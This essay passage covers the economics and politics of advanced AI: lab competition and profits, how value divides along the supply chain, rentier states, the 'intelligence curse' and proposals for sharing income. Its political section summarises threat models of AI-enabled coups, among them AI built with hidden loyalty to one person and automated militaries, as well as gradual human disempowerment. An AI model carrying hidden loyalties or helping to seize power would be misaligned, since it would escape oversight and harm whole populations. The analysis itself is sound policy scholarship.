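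The most serious possibility is that AI speeds up AI research. A laboratory with a better model can use it to build the next one faster. Suppose one laboratory's model has a quality score of 110 and its rival's has 100, and that each year a laboratory's score grows by a percentage equal to a tenth of its current value. In the first year, the leader improves by 11 percent and the rival by 10 percent. After ten years their scores are about 988 and 613. The leader's advantage has grown from 10 percent to 61 percent, although the rival has always been exactly one year behind.

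A leading AI company can use its AI to widen its lead only if research does not get harder as fast as the AI improves. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a better research tool may only keep progress steady, and the company's lead need not grow. Standard Oil had no comparable way to widen its lead, because refining more oil did not teach it to refine ever faster than its competitors.

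### Why rivals keep catching up

In September 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 was clearly ahead of every other model. Korinek and Vipra found that by November 2024 sixteen laboratories had models that beat the original GPT-4. On a popular test in which people choose the better of two answers, OpenAI's best model would be expected to win only 58 percent of the time against the fourth-place company's model. xAI had reached the top three within seventeen months of its founding.

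When two companies sell nearly the same thing, each can take the other's customers by charging slightly less. The price falls until it just covers the cost of serving one more customer. Economists call this *Bertrand competition*, and Korinek and Vipra thought AI pricing in 2024 was close to it. At such prices, a company never earns back what it spent on training.

AI companies can't keep losing money for ever, and a monopoly could follow. Many digital markets had years of competition and heavy losses before one or two survivors began to make large profits. Losses are therefore poor evidence that an industry will stay competitive, because investors may be paying for a chance to own a survivor. Some AI companies have already dropped out. In 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of a smaller rival, Inflection AI, in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal.

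Open-weight models make it harder for the surviving companies to raise prices afterwards. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones, and in October 2025 it put the gap at about three months. A company that tripled its prices would lose customers for whom an open model a few months behind is good enough.

However, someone has to pay for training the free models. Meta could afford to give its Llama models away because it earned its money from advertising. Nvidia benefits from free models because people need chips to run them. It has agreed to buy Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Such companies may stop paying when it no longer suits their business, and fewer of them will keep paying if training costs continue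 to triple.

Customers can also leave. About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and Kahn reports that many contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has been offering lower rates to those who commit for several years to a minimum amount. Individual subscribers may be less willing to switch. Korinek and Vipra point out that a flat monthly fee discourages people from paying for a second service, and that users' habits protect the company already in the lead.

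Prices have fallen, as one would expect under competition. OpenAI cut the price of a given amount of output by 92 percent in less than twenty months after GPT-4 appeared. Anthropic faced milder pressure in 2026. It estimated that price cuts on new models and contract discounts had an effect of about $600 million between the second and third quarters, so without them its revenue would have been only 3 or 4 percent higher. Customers keep moving to newer, more expensive models, so the price of last year's abilities can fall sharply without reducing the average bill very much.

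Even if only three or four model companies survive, they may compete hard. *Supply-Chain Chokepoints and the Reach of Industrial Policy* (2026) cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration is not a reliable measure of market power, since efficient companies also win large shares. If a few companies had similar models and did not collude, the market would be very concentrated, but they might earn little. Korinek and Vipra suggest promoting competition through common technical standards, which make switching easier, and rules that require laboratories to share data or research results. But sharing data can conflict with privacy law, and sharing the methods behind the most capable models may be dangerous.

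### Where a dollar of value goes

An AI model company rents computers from cloud providers, which buy chips, and sells to businesses, which sell to everyone else. Suppose an accountancy firm uses an AI model to do work worth $1 to a client, and pays the model company 20 cents for it. The 20 cents is a guess, but the model company's accounts show roughly where the money goes.

Anthropic spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Sacra. It spent another 45 cents on everything else, for a loss of 3 cents. According to AiSeek's *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (2026), Nvidia made an operating profit of $77.5 billion in its latest quarter, or 67 cents per dollar of sales. The table assumes that half of the spending on compute pays for chips and that all the chips come from Nvidia. Anthropic also uses chips designed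 by Google and Amazon, so the figures are only rough.

| Who receives it | Cents |
|---|---|
| Chipmaker, as profit | 3.9 |
| Making and designing the chips | 1.9 |
| Buildings, power and the cloud provider's profit | 5.8 |
| Model company's staff, sales and other costs | 9.1 |
| Model company, as profit | −0.7 |
| Accountancy firm and its client | 80.0 |
| Total | 100.0 |

Cloud companies may receive more than the table suggests. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud companies as revenue, then records their cut as a sales cost. Part of the 9.1 cents therefore goes to the same companies that rent out the computers.

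If the firm is the only accountant with the model, it can charge the client as much as before and keep the 80 cents. Once its competitors have the model too, they cut their fees, and the client ends up with most of the 80 cents. Ricardo described the same sequence for the first owner of any new machine.

A company that owned the only good model could push the 20 cents up towards a dollar. It would struggle to get the whole dollar by charging everybody the same price, because an answer that helps design a drug is worth more than one that helps write a birthday poem. It could instead charge by the value of the finished work, or stop selling to accountants and open its own accountancy firm. Korinek and Vipra suggest that charging by value might be limited by rules like those for electricity companies, which have to charge similar customers the same price.

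Companies can also own several links in the supply chain. Google designs chips, rents out computers, trains models and puts them into its office software. This may lower prices, since a chain of separate monopolists would add a profit margin at every link. It also lets a company deny its rivals chips or customers. Some suppliers also own part of the companies they supply. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) counts capital as a layer of the industry alongside hardware, data and models. Google and Amazon have both invested in Anthropic, so if Anthropic becomes profitable, part of the gain will go to its suppliers.

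### Profits today and promises for later

The chipmaker NVIDIA is making by far the clearest profit of the companies in this chain. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to late October 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centres. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of its products, was 74.8 percent, and its net profit was $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). That profit was almost four times Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter.

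Nvidia's margin may not last either. The company expects it to fall to 71 or 72 percent in the next quarter, and some of its largest customers are designing their own chips. American regulators are looking into its accounting, which is a reason for some caution about the figures. But a company with no market power could not charge four times the direct cost of its product, even for one quarter.

The model companies have grown quickly without earning much. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Excluding pay in shares and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations, it made a profit of 15 percent of revenue, down from 19 percent. OpenAI lost far more in 2025. Its audited accounts, which a journalist made public, show an operating loss of $20.92 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion, according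 to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors. Nearly half of its costs were payments to Microsoft.

Both companies have promised to spend much more. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. That is about 83 times the $10.8 billion or so in future business that its customers had promised it as of June 2026. In November 2025 Sam Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years.

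These commitments can protect a company by securing compute that its rivals then can't have, but they become dangerous if demand falls short of expectations. A company that has to pay for its computers whether or not anyone uses them will accept almost any price that covers the extra cost of running them. If several companies are in that position at once, prices will collapse. Users would then gain at the investors' expense, much as British railway passengers kept the use of lines on which shareholders had lost heavily in the 1840s.

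Investors can become rich before AI companies make a profit. Anthropic's net loss in the third quarter was $23.3 billion, but almost $22 billion of that was an accounting charge, mainly because its convertible notes, loans that can turn into shares, had become more valuable. The noteholders had therefore already captured part of the profits expected from AI, at least on paper. Anthropic's plan to go public would let others buy shares, though its founders would keep 50.1 percent of the general vote, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

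### Two percent

The best-known estimate of how much innovators keep comes from *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), by the American economist William Nordhaus. He concluded that they kept about 2.2 percent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Buyers got nearly all the rest through lower prices.

Nordhaus looked for innovators' gains in data on productivity, prices and profits in American business outside farming. If companies kept most of the savings from better technology, prices would fall much less than costs, and profits would rise when productivity grew quickly. He found only a weak effect. He estimated that innovators at first kept about 7 percent of the value of their innovations, and that this advantage faded by about 20 percent a year as others copied them. Society continued to benefit after the advantage had gone.

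A simple formula gives about the same result. If *a* is the share that innovators keep at first, *d* the rate at which their advantage fades, and *r* the rate at which one discounts future benefits, then they keep

*a* × *r*/(*r* + *d*)

of the total value. With *a* at 7 percent, *d* at 20 percent and *r* at 9 percent, this comes to 2.2 percent. The table shows what happens if AI companies do better or worse than past innovators.

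| Share kept at first | Advantage never fades | Fades by 5% a year | Fades by 20% a year | Halves every six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 7% | 4.5% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 32% | 16% | 3% |

Any single AI model probably belongs near the right-hand side, since open models catch up within months. But a company that releases a better model every few months keeps renewing its advantage. This depends on the same company being ahead each time, which the loop in which AI speeds up AI research could bring about. A model may also be easier to keep secret than a better loom, because users see only its answers and not its inner workings, although competitors can train their own models on those answers.

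The first large estimate of the consumer surplus from AI also suggests that companies keep only a small part of the value it creates. In 2025 the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson reported experiments in which they asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The average was $98. Across some 82 million users, that came to about $97 billion for all of 2024, while the leading companies took in roughly $7 billion from American users. The companies' revenue was only about 7 percent of the combined total, and they were spending more than they took in.

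The $97 billion estimate may be too high, because people often ask for more money to give something up than they would pay to get it. It also leaves out what businesses gain. The question was about losing all such tools, and someone who would want $98 to live without any of them might want only a dollar or two to switch from ChatGPT to Gemini. This is the main reason no single company can charge $98, though a monopolist could come much closer.

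If AI added $50 trillion a year to the world's output, innovators' 2 percent would still be $1 trillion a year. Nordhaus's figure also covers only profits above the ordinary return on capital. The owners of the computers and power stations would receive that return even if competition left the model companies with no extra profit.

Under full automation, the ordinary return on capital could be most of the economy's income. In Nordhaus's period, the other 98 percent of the gains went mostly to workers, who spent their wages on goods that kept getting cheaper. If labour's share of income goes towards zero, competition will still push the price of AI down to its cost, but that cost will be payments to the owners of chips, buildings and land. People with no assets or income get no consumer surplus from a cheap product, because they still can't afford it. Owners as a group could therefore receive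 nearly everything even if competition stops any one AI company from becoming Bellamy's last trust.

The accounts for 2026 come from companies that need customers and so have to leave them some of the value. Korinek and Vipra point out that if AI could do any mental work, and with suitable machines any physical work, the market for AI would be the whole economy, and a monopoly of it would bring power far beyond business. The monopoly's owner might also have no reason to sell. A company whose machines could grow food, build houses and make more machines could supply its owners directly and would no longer have to offer anyone else a good price.

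## Political power when rulers no longer need the population

Rulers have usually needed the people they rule, and so have had to share something with them. Workers produced the country's wealth, taxpayers handed over part of it, and soldiers and officials made everyone else obey. All of these people can refuse to cooperate, which gives them some influence even in countries without elections. If machines could replace them, a ruler could ignore a strike, a tax revolt or a mutiny. The elite in this argument is whoever commands the machines, perhaps a head of state, a general or the founder of an AI company.

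### The crews of the airships

In his novel *Cæsar's Column* (1890), Ignatius Donnelly, a former congressman from Minnesota, imagined an oligarchy that depends on a single group of soldiers. In the New York of 1988, a council of rich men governs a desperate population that outnumbers it a thousand to one. The council relies on ten thousand airships, popularly called the Demons, which drop poison-gas bombs on rebels. The crews know how much the council needs them. Their commander, General Quincy, asks for salaries ranging from $5,000 a year for a common soldier to $25,000 for himself, and the council agrees without argument.

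Once Quincy has left, the council's president, Prince Cabano, reminds the others that the Mamelukes, who were slave soldiers, overthrew the rulers of Egypt. He wants the crews to crush the coming revolt. The council would then build ten thousand more airships, train new men under a council member's relative, execute the old officers and imprison the old crews for life. From then on, only "men of our own caste" would keep the bombs. But the narrator, who is hiding nearby, overhears the plan and repeats it to Quincy at a meeting of the rebels. Quincy agrees to change sides for $50 million. When the revolt comes, the airships bomb the government's troops, and the rebels massacre the rich and build a column out of the corpses.

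Donnelly wrote in his preface that he wanted to warn the rich and did not want a revolution. The novel is crude, and its antisemitic passages blame Jewish bankers for Europe's misery, but Donnelly understood the bargain between rulers and soldiers. The rebels' $50 million came to $5,000 for each of the ten thousand airships, which was one common soldier's pay for a year and less than the council would have paid a crew in that time. The crews had a better reason to change sides, because the council meant to get rid of them once they had put down the revolt and were no longer needed.

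### Crews that cannot change sides

Cabano's plan would not have solved his problem for long, since his relatives could have made the same demands once they commanded the fleet. Machine crews would need no pay and have no lives to lose. They also would not change sides if their master planned a massacre, unless someone had built them to refuse.

Human soldiers have sometimes protected civilians by refusing to attack them, but not always. In Manchester in 1819, mounted troops charged the crowd. In February 1917, soldiers in Petrograd mutinied after their officers ordered them to fire on demonstrators, and the Tsar abdicated within a week. A ruler considering such an order cannot be sure the troops will obey, and that doubt may prevent some massacres.

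Someone would still have to build, program and repair machine soldiers, so a few engineers could end up in Quincy's position. If AI took over their work too, the ruler would need hardly anyone, but he would depend on the AI doing what he intended and on nobody else having changed its instructions.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, applies this reasoning to modern states, including established democracies. Today even dictators rely on other people, which spreads power through society. The report warns that leaders could replace staff with AI that obeys them personally, that someone could build hidden loyalty to one person into systems that everyone trusts, and that a few people could keep the most capable models to themselves. A coup would not require full automation of the economy. Automating part of the armed forces might be enough,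 because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army did not intervene.

The danger depends on AI and robots far more capable than today's, and no army can yet do without soldiers. Forethought recommends preparing now, with AI systems that follow the law even when a leader orders otherwise, independent checks for hidden loyalties in those systems, and several suppliers of military AI. It also recommends that no one person be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Most leaders have a selfish reason to accept such limits, because a leader who might lose a struggle for power is safer if nobody can start one. A leader who already expects to win lacks that reason, so the limits are easier to agree on early.

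### Why elites extended the vote

Quincy's crews could not trust the council's promises, and the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson think similar distrust produced democracy. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), they asked why nineteenth-century European elites gave poor people the vote instead of money.

Suppose a country produces 100 a year, of which the population normally receives 40. A revolution would destroy much of the economy but leave the population with 60 a year from then on and the elite with nothing. People can organise a revolution only in certain years, perhaps after a bad harvest. The elite can offer handouts in those years, but everyone knows the handouts will stop once the danger has passed.

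| Years in which people could revolt | Most that handouts could give them, on average | What the elite has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 9 in 10 | 94 | Pay handouts |
| 1 in 10 | 46 | Extend the vote |
| None | 40 | Nothing |

In the middle row, people would do better by revolting even if the elite gave away all 100 in every dangerous year. The elite therefore has to offer something that lasts. The vote does, because it lets people set taxes every year. If that gives them 65, they have no reason to revolt, and the elite keeps 35. In the top row, the threat is nearly constant, so people can rely on the handouts without having the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson suggested that this might be why Germany, with its strong socialist movement, built a welfare state before it became a democracy.

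Machine soldiers could move a country to the bottom row. People who see this coming have good reason to demand lasting rights while they can still threaten their rulers. But voting rights have lasted partly because governments continued to need people to collect taxes and keep order, and a government that needed nobody might be able to revoke those rights.

The best evidence for the theory comes from Britain's Reform Act of 1832. In 1830 and 1831, farm labourers in the Swing riots smashed threshing machines and burned hayricks across southern and eastern England. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck, in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution* (2015), counted the riots within ten kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. Voters in constituencies with more riots nearby elected more supporters of reform in 1831. Few men could vote, so these results show how a privileged minority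 reacted to nearby violence.

The labourers got nothing from the Act. It raised the share of men who could vote in England and Wales to about 18 percent, but most of the new voters were middle class. The courts hanged 19 rioters and transported almost 500 to Australia. In 1842 the working-class Chartist movement presented a petition with more than three million signatures demanding the vote for all men, and Parliament refused. In 1848 the government needed help to control the Chartists and enrolled tens of thousands of special constables, many of them from the middle class that had gained the vote in 1832.

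Reform also had motives other than fear. Aidt and Franck (2019) studied the Commons vote of March 1831, which reformers won by 302 to 301. They found that peaceful campaigning and public support mattered, and that some members backed the bill because their counties would gain seats. Violence in towns had some influence on members, but violence in the countryside did not. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico (2004) argue that much of the elite wanted a wider vote because politicians with more voters to please would spend less on favours and more on public services such as clean water. On that account, elites might share power without being threatened, but only while they live in the same towns and catch the same diseases as everyone else.

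The need for soldiers may have mattered more in the twentieth century. In 1918, after a war that had required millions of soldiers and munitions workers, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men and to most women over 30. That reform, like the one in 1832, had many causes, so British history supports the claim that being needed helps people gain power, but does not show that this is the only way they can gain it.

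### States that live on oil

A few governments already have income that hardly depends on their people's work. Political scientists call them *rentier states* because they live on rent from oil or minerals. Ross's *Politics of the resource curse* traces the modern use of this idea to scholars of the Middle East in the 1970s. It also quotes Ricardo, who noticed that Spain and Portugal owned the gold and silver mines yet were nearly the "most beggarly" countries in Europe.

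In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) see resource-rich states as a preview of an economy run by AI. The Democratic Republic of Congo has minerals worth an estimated $24 trillion, yet about 73.5 percent of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. A government that can sell minerals needs a road from the mine to the port, but gains little revenue from schools.

Oil money does not always have this effect. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Each country was desperately poor in the early 1970s, then had one autocrat for decades, and received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109. *Position*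 (2026), a paper that recommends taxing the use of AI, counts Oman among the oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to fear of rebellion. Oman's sultan came to power during a left-wing rebellion in the province of Dhofar and spent heavily on public services to keep the rest of the country loyal. Equatorial Guinea's president faced no comparable threat from the population. This explanation fits Acemoglu and Robinson's theory. It also means that Oman's example offers little reassurance about AI, because a ruler with the same income might behave like Equatorial Guinea's president if machines could put down any rebellion.

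Norway shared its oil money without any threat of revolt, and its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen. But Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, though those already fairly democratic did not.

Scholars dispute the link between oil and dictatorship. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, point out that the United States and Canada industrialised with the help of resource revenues and stayed democratic, and that oil revenue arguably sustained democracy in Venezuela for decades. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over more than a century and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) replied that the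 tendency appears only after the 1970s, when governments took over oil companies and began to collect most of the profits. If they are right, AI profits spread among many private owners would give a ruler less independence than profits that go straight to the government.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine argue that governments and companies invest in people because people produce income for them and can threaten their hold on power, by voting or revolting. AI could remove the income motive first. Powerful organisations would then earn their money from AI and no longer have a reason to invest in people, which Drago and Laine call the "intelligence curse".

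Suppose it costs a state £100,000 to educate a child, and this raises her lifetime earnings by £500,000. With taxes at 30 percent, the state gets back £150,000, so even a government that cares only about revenue will build schools. If machines can do anything the child learns to do, and her education adds nothing to her earnings, the state loses the whole £100,000. Drago and Laine argue that even if parents still want human teachers, that won't help if nobody will pay for the school.

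They expect this curse to be stronger than the one affecting oil states. Oil runs out, which gives its owners a reason to develop other industries, and oil states still employ people as soldiers, officials and drillers. They suggest that the curse would be taking hold if governments came to depend on AI companies about as much as oil states depend on oil. Taxes on companies made up 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil provides about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. The measure has limits, since Norwegians live very well at 30 percent.

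Past technologies have changed who matters to rulers. Drago and Laine borrow an example from *Anarchy as Architect* (MacInnes and colleagues, 2024). Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of charioteers could have bronze weapons, and they dominated the battlefield. Iron was common enough to arm many ordinary men, and power and wealth then became less concentrated. Machine soldiers could have the opposite effect, making power and wealth more concentrated.

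The argument is stronger on what governments would gain by neglecting people than on whether they would do it. Retired people produce little and do not fight, yet Social Security, which mainly supports them, is the largest item of American federal spending. They vote in large numbers, and younger people expect to be old too. Votes can therefore protect people whom the economy does not need. But votes may not be retirees' only protection, since the officials who send out the payments, and the police who would face protests if the payments stopped, also have parents and expect to retire.

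### Losing control without a takeover

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control even if nobody wanted them to. They think economies, governments and cultures have served human needs fairly well partly because these systems could not run without people. AI could take over the work a piece at a time, and each step might look sensible. This scenario differs from a coup, which someone must plan, and from the intelligence curse, which depends on people in power following their own interests.

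A company lets AI choose its suppliers because rivals that do so have lower costs. The tax office uses AI because it finds more fraud. Ministers ask AI to draft laws because the economy has become too complicated for their staff. Voters can still replace the ministers, but the new ministers need the same systems and understand them no better. The state also has more reason to listen to AI companies as more of its revenue comes from them. Eventually people may have hardly any ability to change what happens, even though they keep the right to decide.

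Competition makes it hard for any one country to spend more on its people at the expense of growth. If one country reinvests enough to grow by 20 percent a year, and another grows by 15 percent because it spends more on its people, the first economy will more than double in size relative to the second within twenty years. The second country may then be unable to defend itself. This pressure is an argument for agreements between countries, though it applies less to countries that face no serious rival.

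Gradual disempowerment could leave no human elite, because owners and ministers might understand AI systems as little as everyone else does. This is the hardest of these arguments to test, since the early stages would look like ordinary progress. People already rely on systems they do not understand, such as air traffic control, but can still shut them down or change the rules. The argument requires that people lose this ability in many areas at once, without a disaster that prompts them to regain it.

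Poor countries might lose influence first. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (2026) contrasts colonial powers, which needed labour and raw materials from the places they exploited, with an AI economy that might need neither. In the paper's hopeful scenario, AI gives people in remote regions the same medical and educational help as people in rich cities. Poor countries could get this help and still lose influence, because a village may have an excellent AI doctor but no say over the company that runs it.

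### Fortunes, votes and giving pledges

Owners might also gain control of a democracy without abolishing it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that a few people could become so rich that they effectively controlled government policy. He argued that democracy ultimately depends on the economy's need for the population. He noted that John D. Rockefeller's fortune equaled about 2 percent of American output in the late nineteenth century. The same share was worth about $600 billion when Amodei wrote, and Elon Musk's fortune was already larger. Amodei thought AI could produce fortunes of several trillion dollars.

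A $1 trillion fortune earning 5 percent a year brings in $50 billion annually. Candidates, parties and outside groups spent a total of about $16 billion on the 2024 American federal elections. The owner of such a fortune could therefore outspend all of them combined from a single year's income. Money has limited power to win votes, since well-funded candidates often lose, but it can also buy newspapers, hire lobbyists and fund research institutes. Tocqueville thought that wealth often kept people out of office in democracies, but a rich person can influence policy without holding office.

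Researchers disagree about how much political influence the rich already have. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) compared American opinion on 1,779 policy questions with what the government did. Once they accounted for the views of the affluent and of interest groups, the average citizen's views made almost no difference. Later work using the same data found that rich and middle-income Americans agreed on about nine questions in ten, and that the rich got their way 53 percent of the time when the two groups disagreed. The middle class therefore still has political influence despite present inequality, but most of its members also still have jobs that the economy needs.

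Rich people who give away their wealth may keep their power. Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. Under the company's plans, as described in Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (October 2026), the founders own a holding company whose single share carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything except the election of most directors. They keep that vote however much of their other stock they give away. If they owned 10 percent of Anthropic between them, for example, they could give away 80 percent of that stake, keep 2 percent of the company, and still win every such vote on which they agreed.

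The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, so the founders do not have complete control. Its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. The founders' special vote ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The Trust's power has no end date, although an amendment could change it. Public shareholders will have almost no control, which could help Anthropic put safety ahead of profit when investors object. But if the founders and trustees made a bad decision together, the other shareholders could not overrule them, and only governments, courts, customers or staff could stop it.

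Mark Zuckerberg had tried something similar. In 2015 he and his wife pledged to give away 99 percent of their Facebook shares during their lives. The company then proposed a class of non-voting shares, which would have let him give away most of his stock and stay in charge. Shareholders sued, and Facebook dropped the plan in 2017. Giving pledges can do a great deal of good, but they address who has the money rather than Amodei's worry about who has the influence.

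The table compares the four modern arguments.

| Argument | Who ends up in control | Does anyone have to intend it? | What other people lose first |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled coups | One leader or a small group | Yes | The power of soldiers and officials to refuse orders |
| Intelligence curse | States and companies that earn their income from AI | No, they only have to follow their interests | Investment in schools, health and jobs |
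| Gradual disempowerment | Perhaps no human | No | The ability to understand and change decisions |
| Concentrated wealth | The richest owners | They have to want influence over policy, but need not want to end democracy | Influence over elected politicians |

One of these dangers could also lead to another. A government that neglects its people might be easier to overthrow in a coup, because fewer of them would defend it.

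### Whether democracy can outlast useful work

Trammell and Patel think voters could keep control of the state even after their work has lost most of its value. They expect full automation to make redistribution easier as long as democracy lasts. Governments now let people keep much of what they earn so that they will work hard and start businesses, but neither would matter under full automation. Voters also tend to see income from inherited capital as less deserved than wages.

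They also question whether power comes only from being needed, since a group that produces nothing can still have power if it could do serious damage. They hope societies can give many people enough power to demand a say in the laws without letting anyone cause a catastrophe. They compare this to how people who once kept fit through physical work started going to the gym when that work disappeared. A society could deliberately maintain the shared power that used to come with jobs, above all by spreading the ownership of capital.

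Kulveit replied that, besides their role in the economy, people keep control of the state by doing its thinking, staffing its police and army, voting, and being able to revolt. He expects AI to weaken all of these at about the same time as it replaces workers. He also thinks people would get little protection from threatening destruction, because weapons that kill people do not much endanger a state that runs on machines, and rulers would have a reason to watch a population that could do great damage more closely or to want it smaller.

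Kulveit's is the stronger argument about violence. A threat that works only if people are willing to cause a catastrophe is a dangerous basis for democracy, and machines would make revolts easier to detect and suppress. There is already some evidence of this. In *AI-tocracy*, Martin Beraja and colleagues (2023) found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. But Kulveit's claim that all the supports would weaken together is less certain. A country could automate its tax office and still require human judges, officers and election officials. This would be less efficient, and rival states might not accept the same inefficiency, but many democracies already accept slow courts and divided government for the sake of safety.

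Owners also have reason to worry about the state. In *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026), Kulveit criticises Trammell and Patel, among others, for taking property rights for granted. Ownership is often a record in a state or company database, which is worth little unless the state enforces it. Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia when police arrested him in 2003, and a state company later took over most of his oil business. If a ruler controlled the machines that enforce the law, private owners might lose their fortunes soon after the rest of the population lost its influence.

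Kulveit warns that a forecast can rest on many such assumptions. If ten assumptions are independent and each has a 60 percent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 0.6 percent. But secure property, fair courts and honest elections tend to survive or fail together, so the true chance could be much higher, up to 60 percent if the assumptions were either all right or all wrong.

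AI could also strengthen citizens and institutions. It can give people cheap legal advice, search public accounts for corruption, and explain a long bill before Parliament votes on it. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues (2024) tested an AI mediator that wrote statements for British discussion groups to agree on. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and the groups ended up less divided. Such tools help people decide what they want but don't force a ruler to act on it. Drago and Laine therefore also want to give as many people as possible AI that serves its individual users, so that people stay economically useful and keep some bargaining power.

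*Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues that radical new institutions for steering the far future could become illiberal in practice, and that it would be better to adapt existing ones. Millions of people already know how to use elections, courts and a free press, and would notice if they disappeared. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* accepts that cheap AI labour removes a major reason for states to serve their citizens, but still predicts that existing democracies will continue for at least a while.

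Countries that are democratic before AI replaces their workers would start in Norway's position rather than Equatorial Guinea's. But oil has never replaced Norway's workers. The government still gets most of its revenue from other sources, and it still needs Norwegians as soldiers, police officers and civil servants.

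## Proposals for sharing ownership and income

People who still control their government can use it to share the gains from AI, if they can agree on what to take from the owners and what form to distribute it in. Reformers were already arguing about this in the age of steam. Some wanted each worker to own a share of the machines, some wanted everyone to own them together, and others hoped workers would save and buy property.

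### Plans from the age of steam

Thomas Skidmore, in *The Rights of Man to Property!* (1829), argued that poor people could not get rid of machines because they kept buying what the machines made. A labourer who cursed the factories for taking his work still bought their cheap coats. Lower prices raised demand, but Skidmore expected inventions to destroy work faster than they created it, until nobody wanted the labour of the poor. He concluded that the poor should take over the steam engine, the factories, foundries, ships and farmland.

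Skidmore, a New York machinist, liked machines. He called wealth "the power to make prisoners of our fellow men", since a man can have a marble palace only if he can make others build it. Machines could provide the same wealth without making prisoners of anyone. By the figures he quoted, a handwritten Bible cost £30 in 1272, or 4,800 days of a labourer's pay, while a printed one in his own time cost one day's pay. The printing press had done as much for the labourer as if he had captured 4,800 men and made them work for nothing.

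The full title of Skidmore's book describes his plan to divide property equally among living adults and then give each member of later generations an equal share on reaching adulthood. He would have abolished inheritance and used the property of the dead to supply the shares of the young. Some people would still have become richer than others during their lifetimes. In November 1829 the Workingmen's ticket, which came out of the movement Skidmore led, won nearly a third of the vote in New York, according to Commonplace's *Radical Revisions*. More moderate leaders soon forced him out.

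In *The Soul of Man under Socialism* (February 1891), Oscar Wilde called for common ownership of machines. He imagined a machine that does the work of five hundred men. Its owner keeps everything it makes, while the men go hungry and start to steal. If everyone owned the machine, Wilde argued, everyone would gain. He wanted machines to do the mining, stoke the steamers and clean the streets. But he warned that if governments held economic as well as political power, people would end up worse off than before. He proposed making the state a voluntary association that produced necessities, which left open who would decide what the machines did.

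Three months after Wilde's essay, Pope Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, an encyclical (a letter of church teaching) on the condition of workers. He defended private property against the socialists but objected to a society in which one class held power because it held wealth. He wanted the law to help as many people as possible become owners. He also thought employers should pay enough for a careful worker to support a family, save a little, and then buy property such as a piece of land.

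Leo XIII's plan depends on wages, so it would fail if machines eliminated them. Skidmore's and Wilde's plans could work without wages, but both begin by taking property from people who have strong reason to resist.

### Paying an income or giving a share

Milanovic (2026), in *Three types of literature regarding the world of AI*, describes three responses if capital takes a growing share of income. A government could guarantee an income to people who lose their work. It could give every citizen shares in the top AI companies, with no right to resell them. Or it could nationalise the companies and pay out their profits through a public fund.

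A *universal basic income* goes further than Milanovic's guaranteed income because it pays everyone the same regular amount, whether or not they have lost a job. It is simple but expensive. Paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of national output.

Critics have long objected that people who receive a basic income will stop working. Growiec and colleagues report that experiments generally find small effects. In a German trial that paid €1,200 a month for three years, recipients worked about as much as people who received nothing. In a larger American trial, people on low incomes who received $1,000 a month worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group. But everyone in these trials knew the money would stop, and people might quit more readily if the payments were for life. Milanovic worries more about the psychological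 and social effects of living without work, which a payment does not remove.

According to Growiec and colleagues, no country has adopted a permanent basic income. The Marshall Islands came close in late 2025, when it began paying each resident citizen about $200 a quarter from a trust fund that the United States helped finance.

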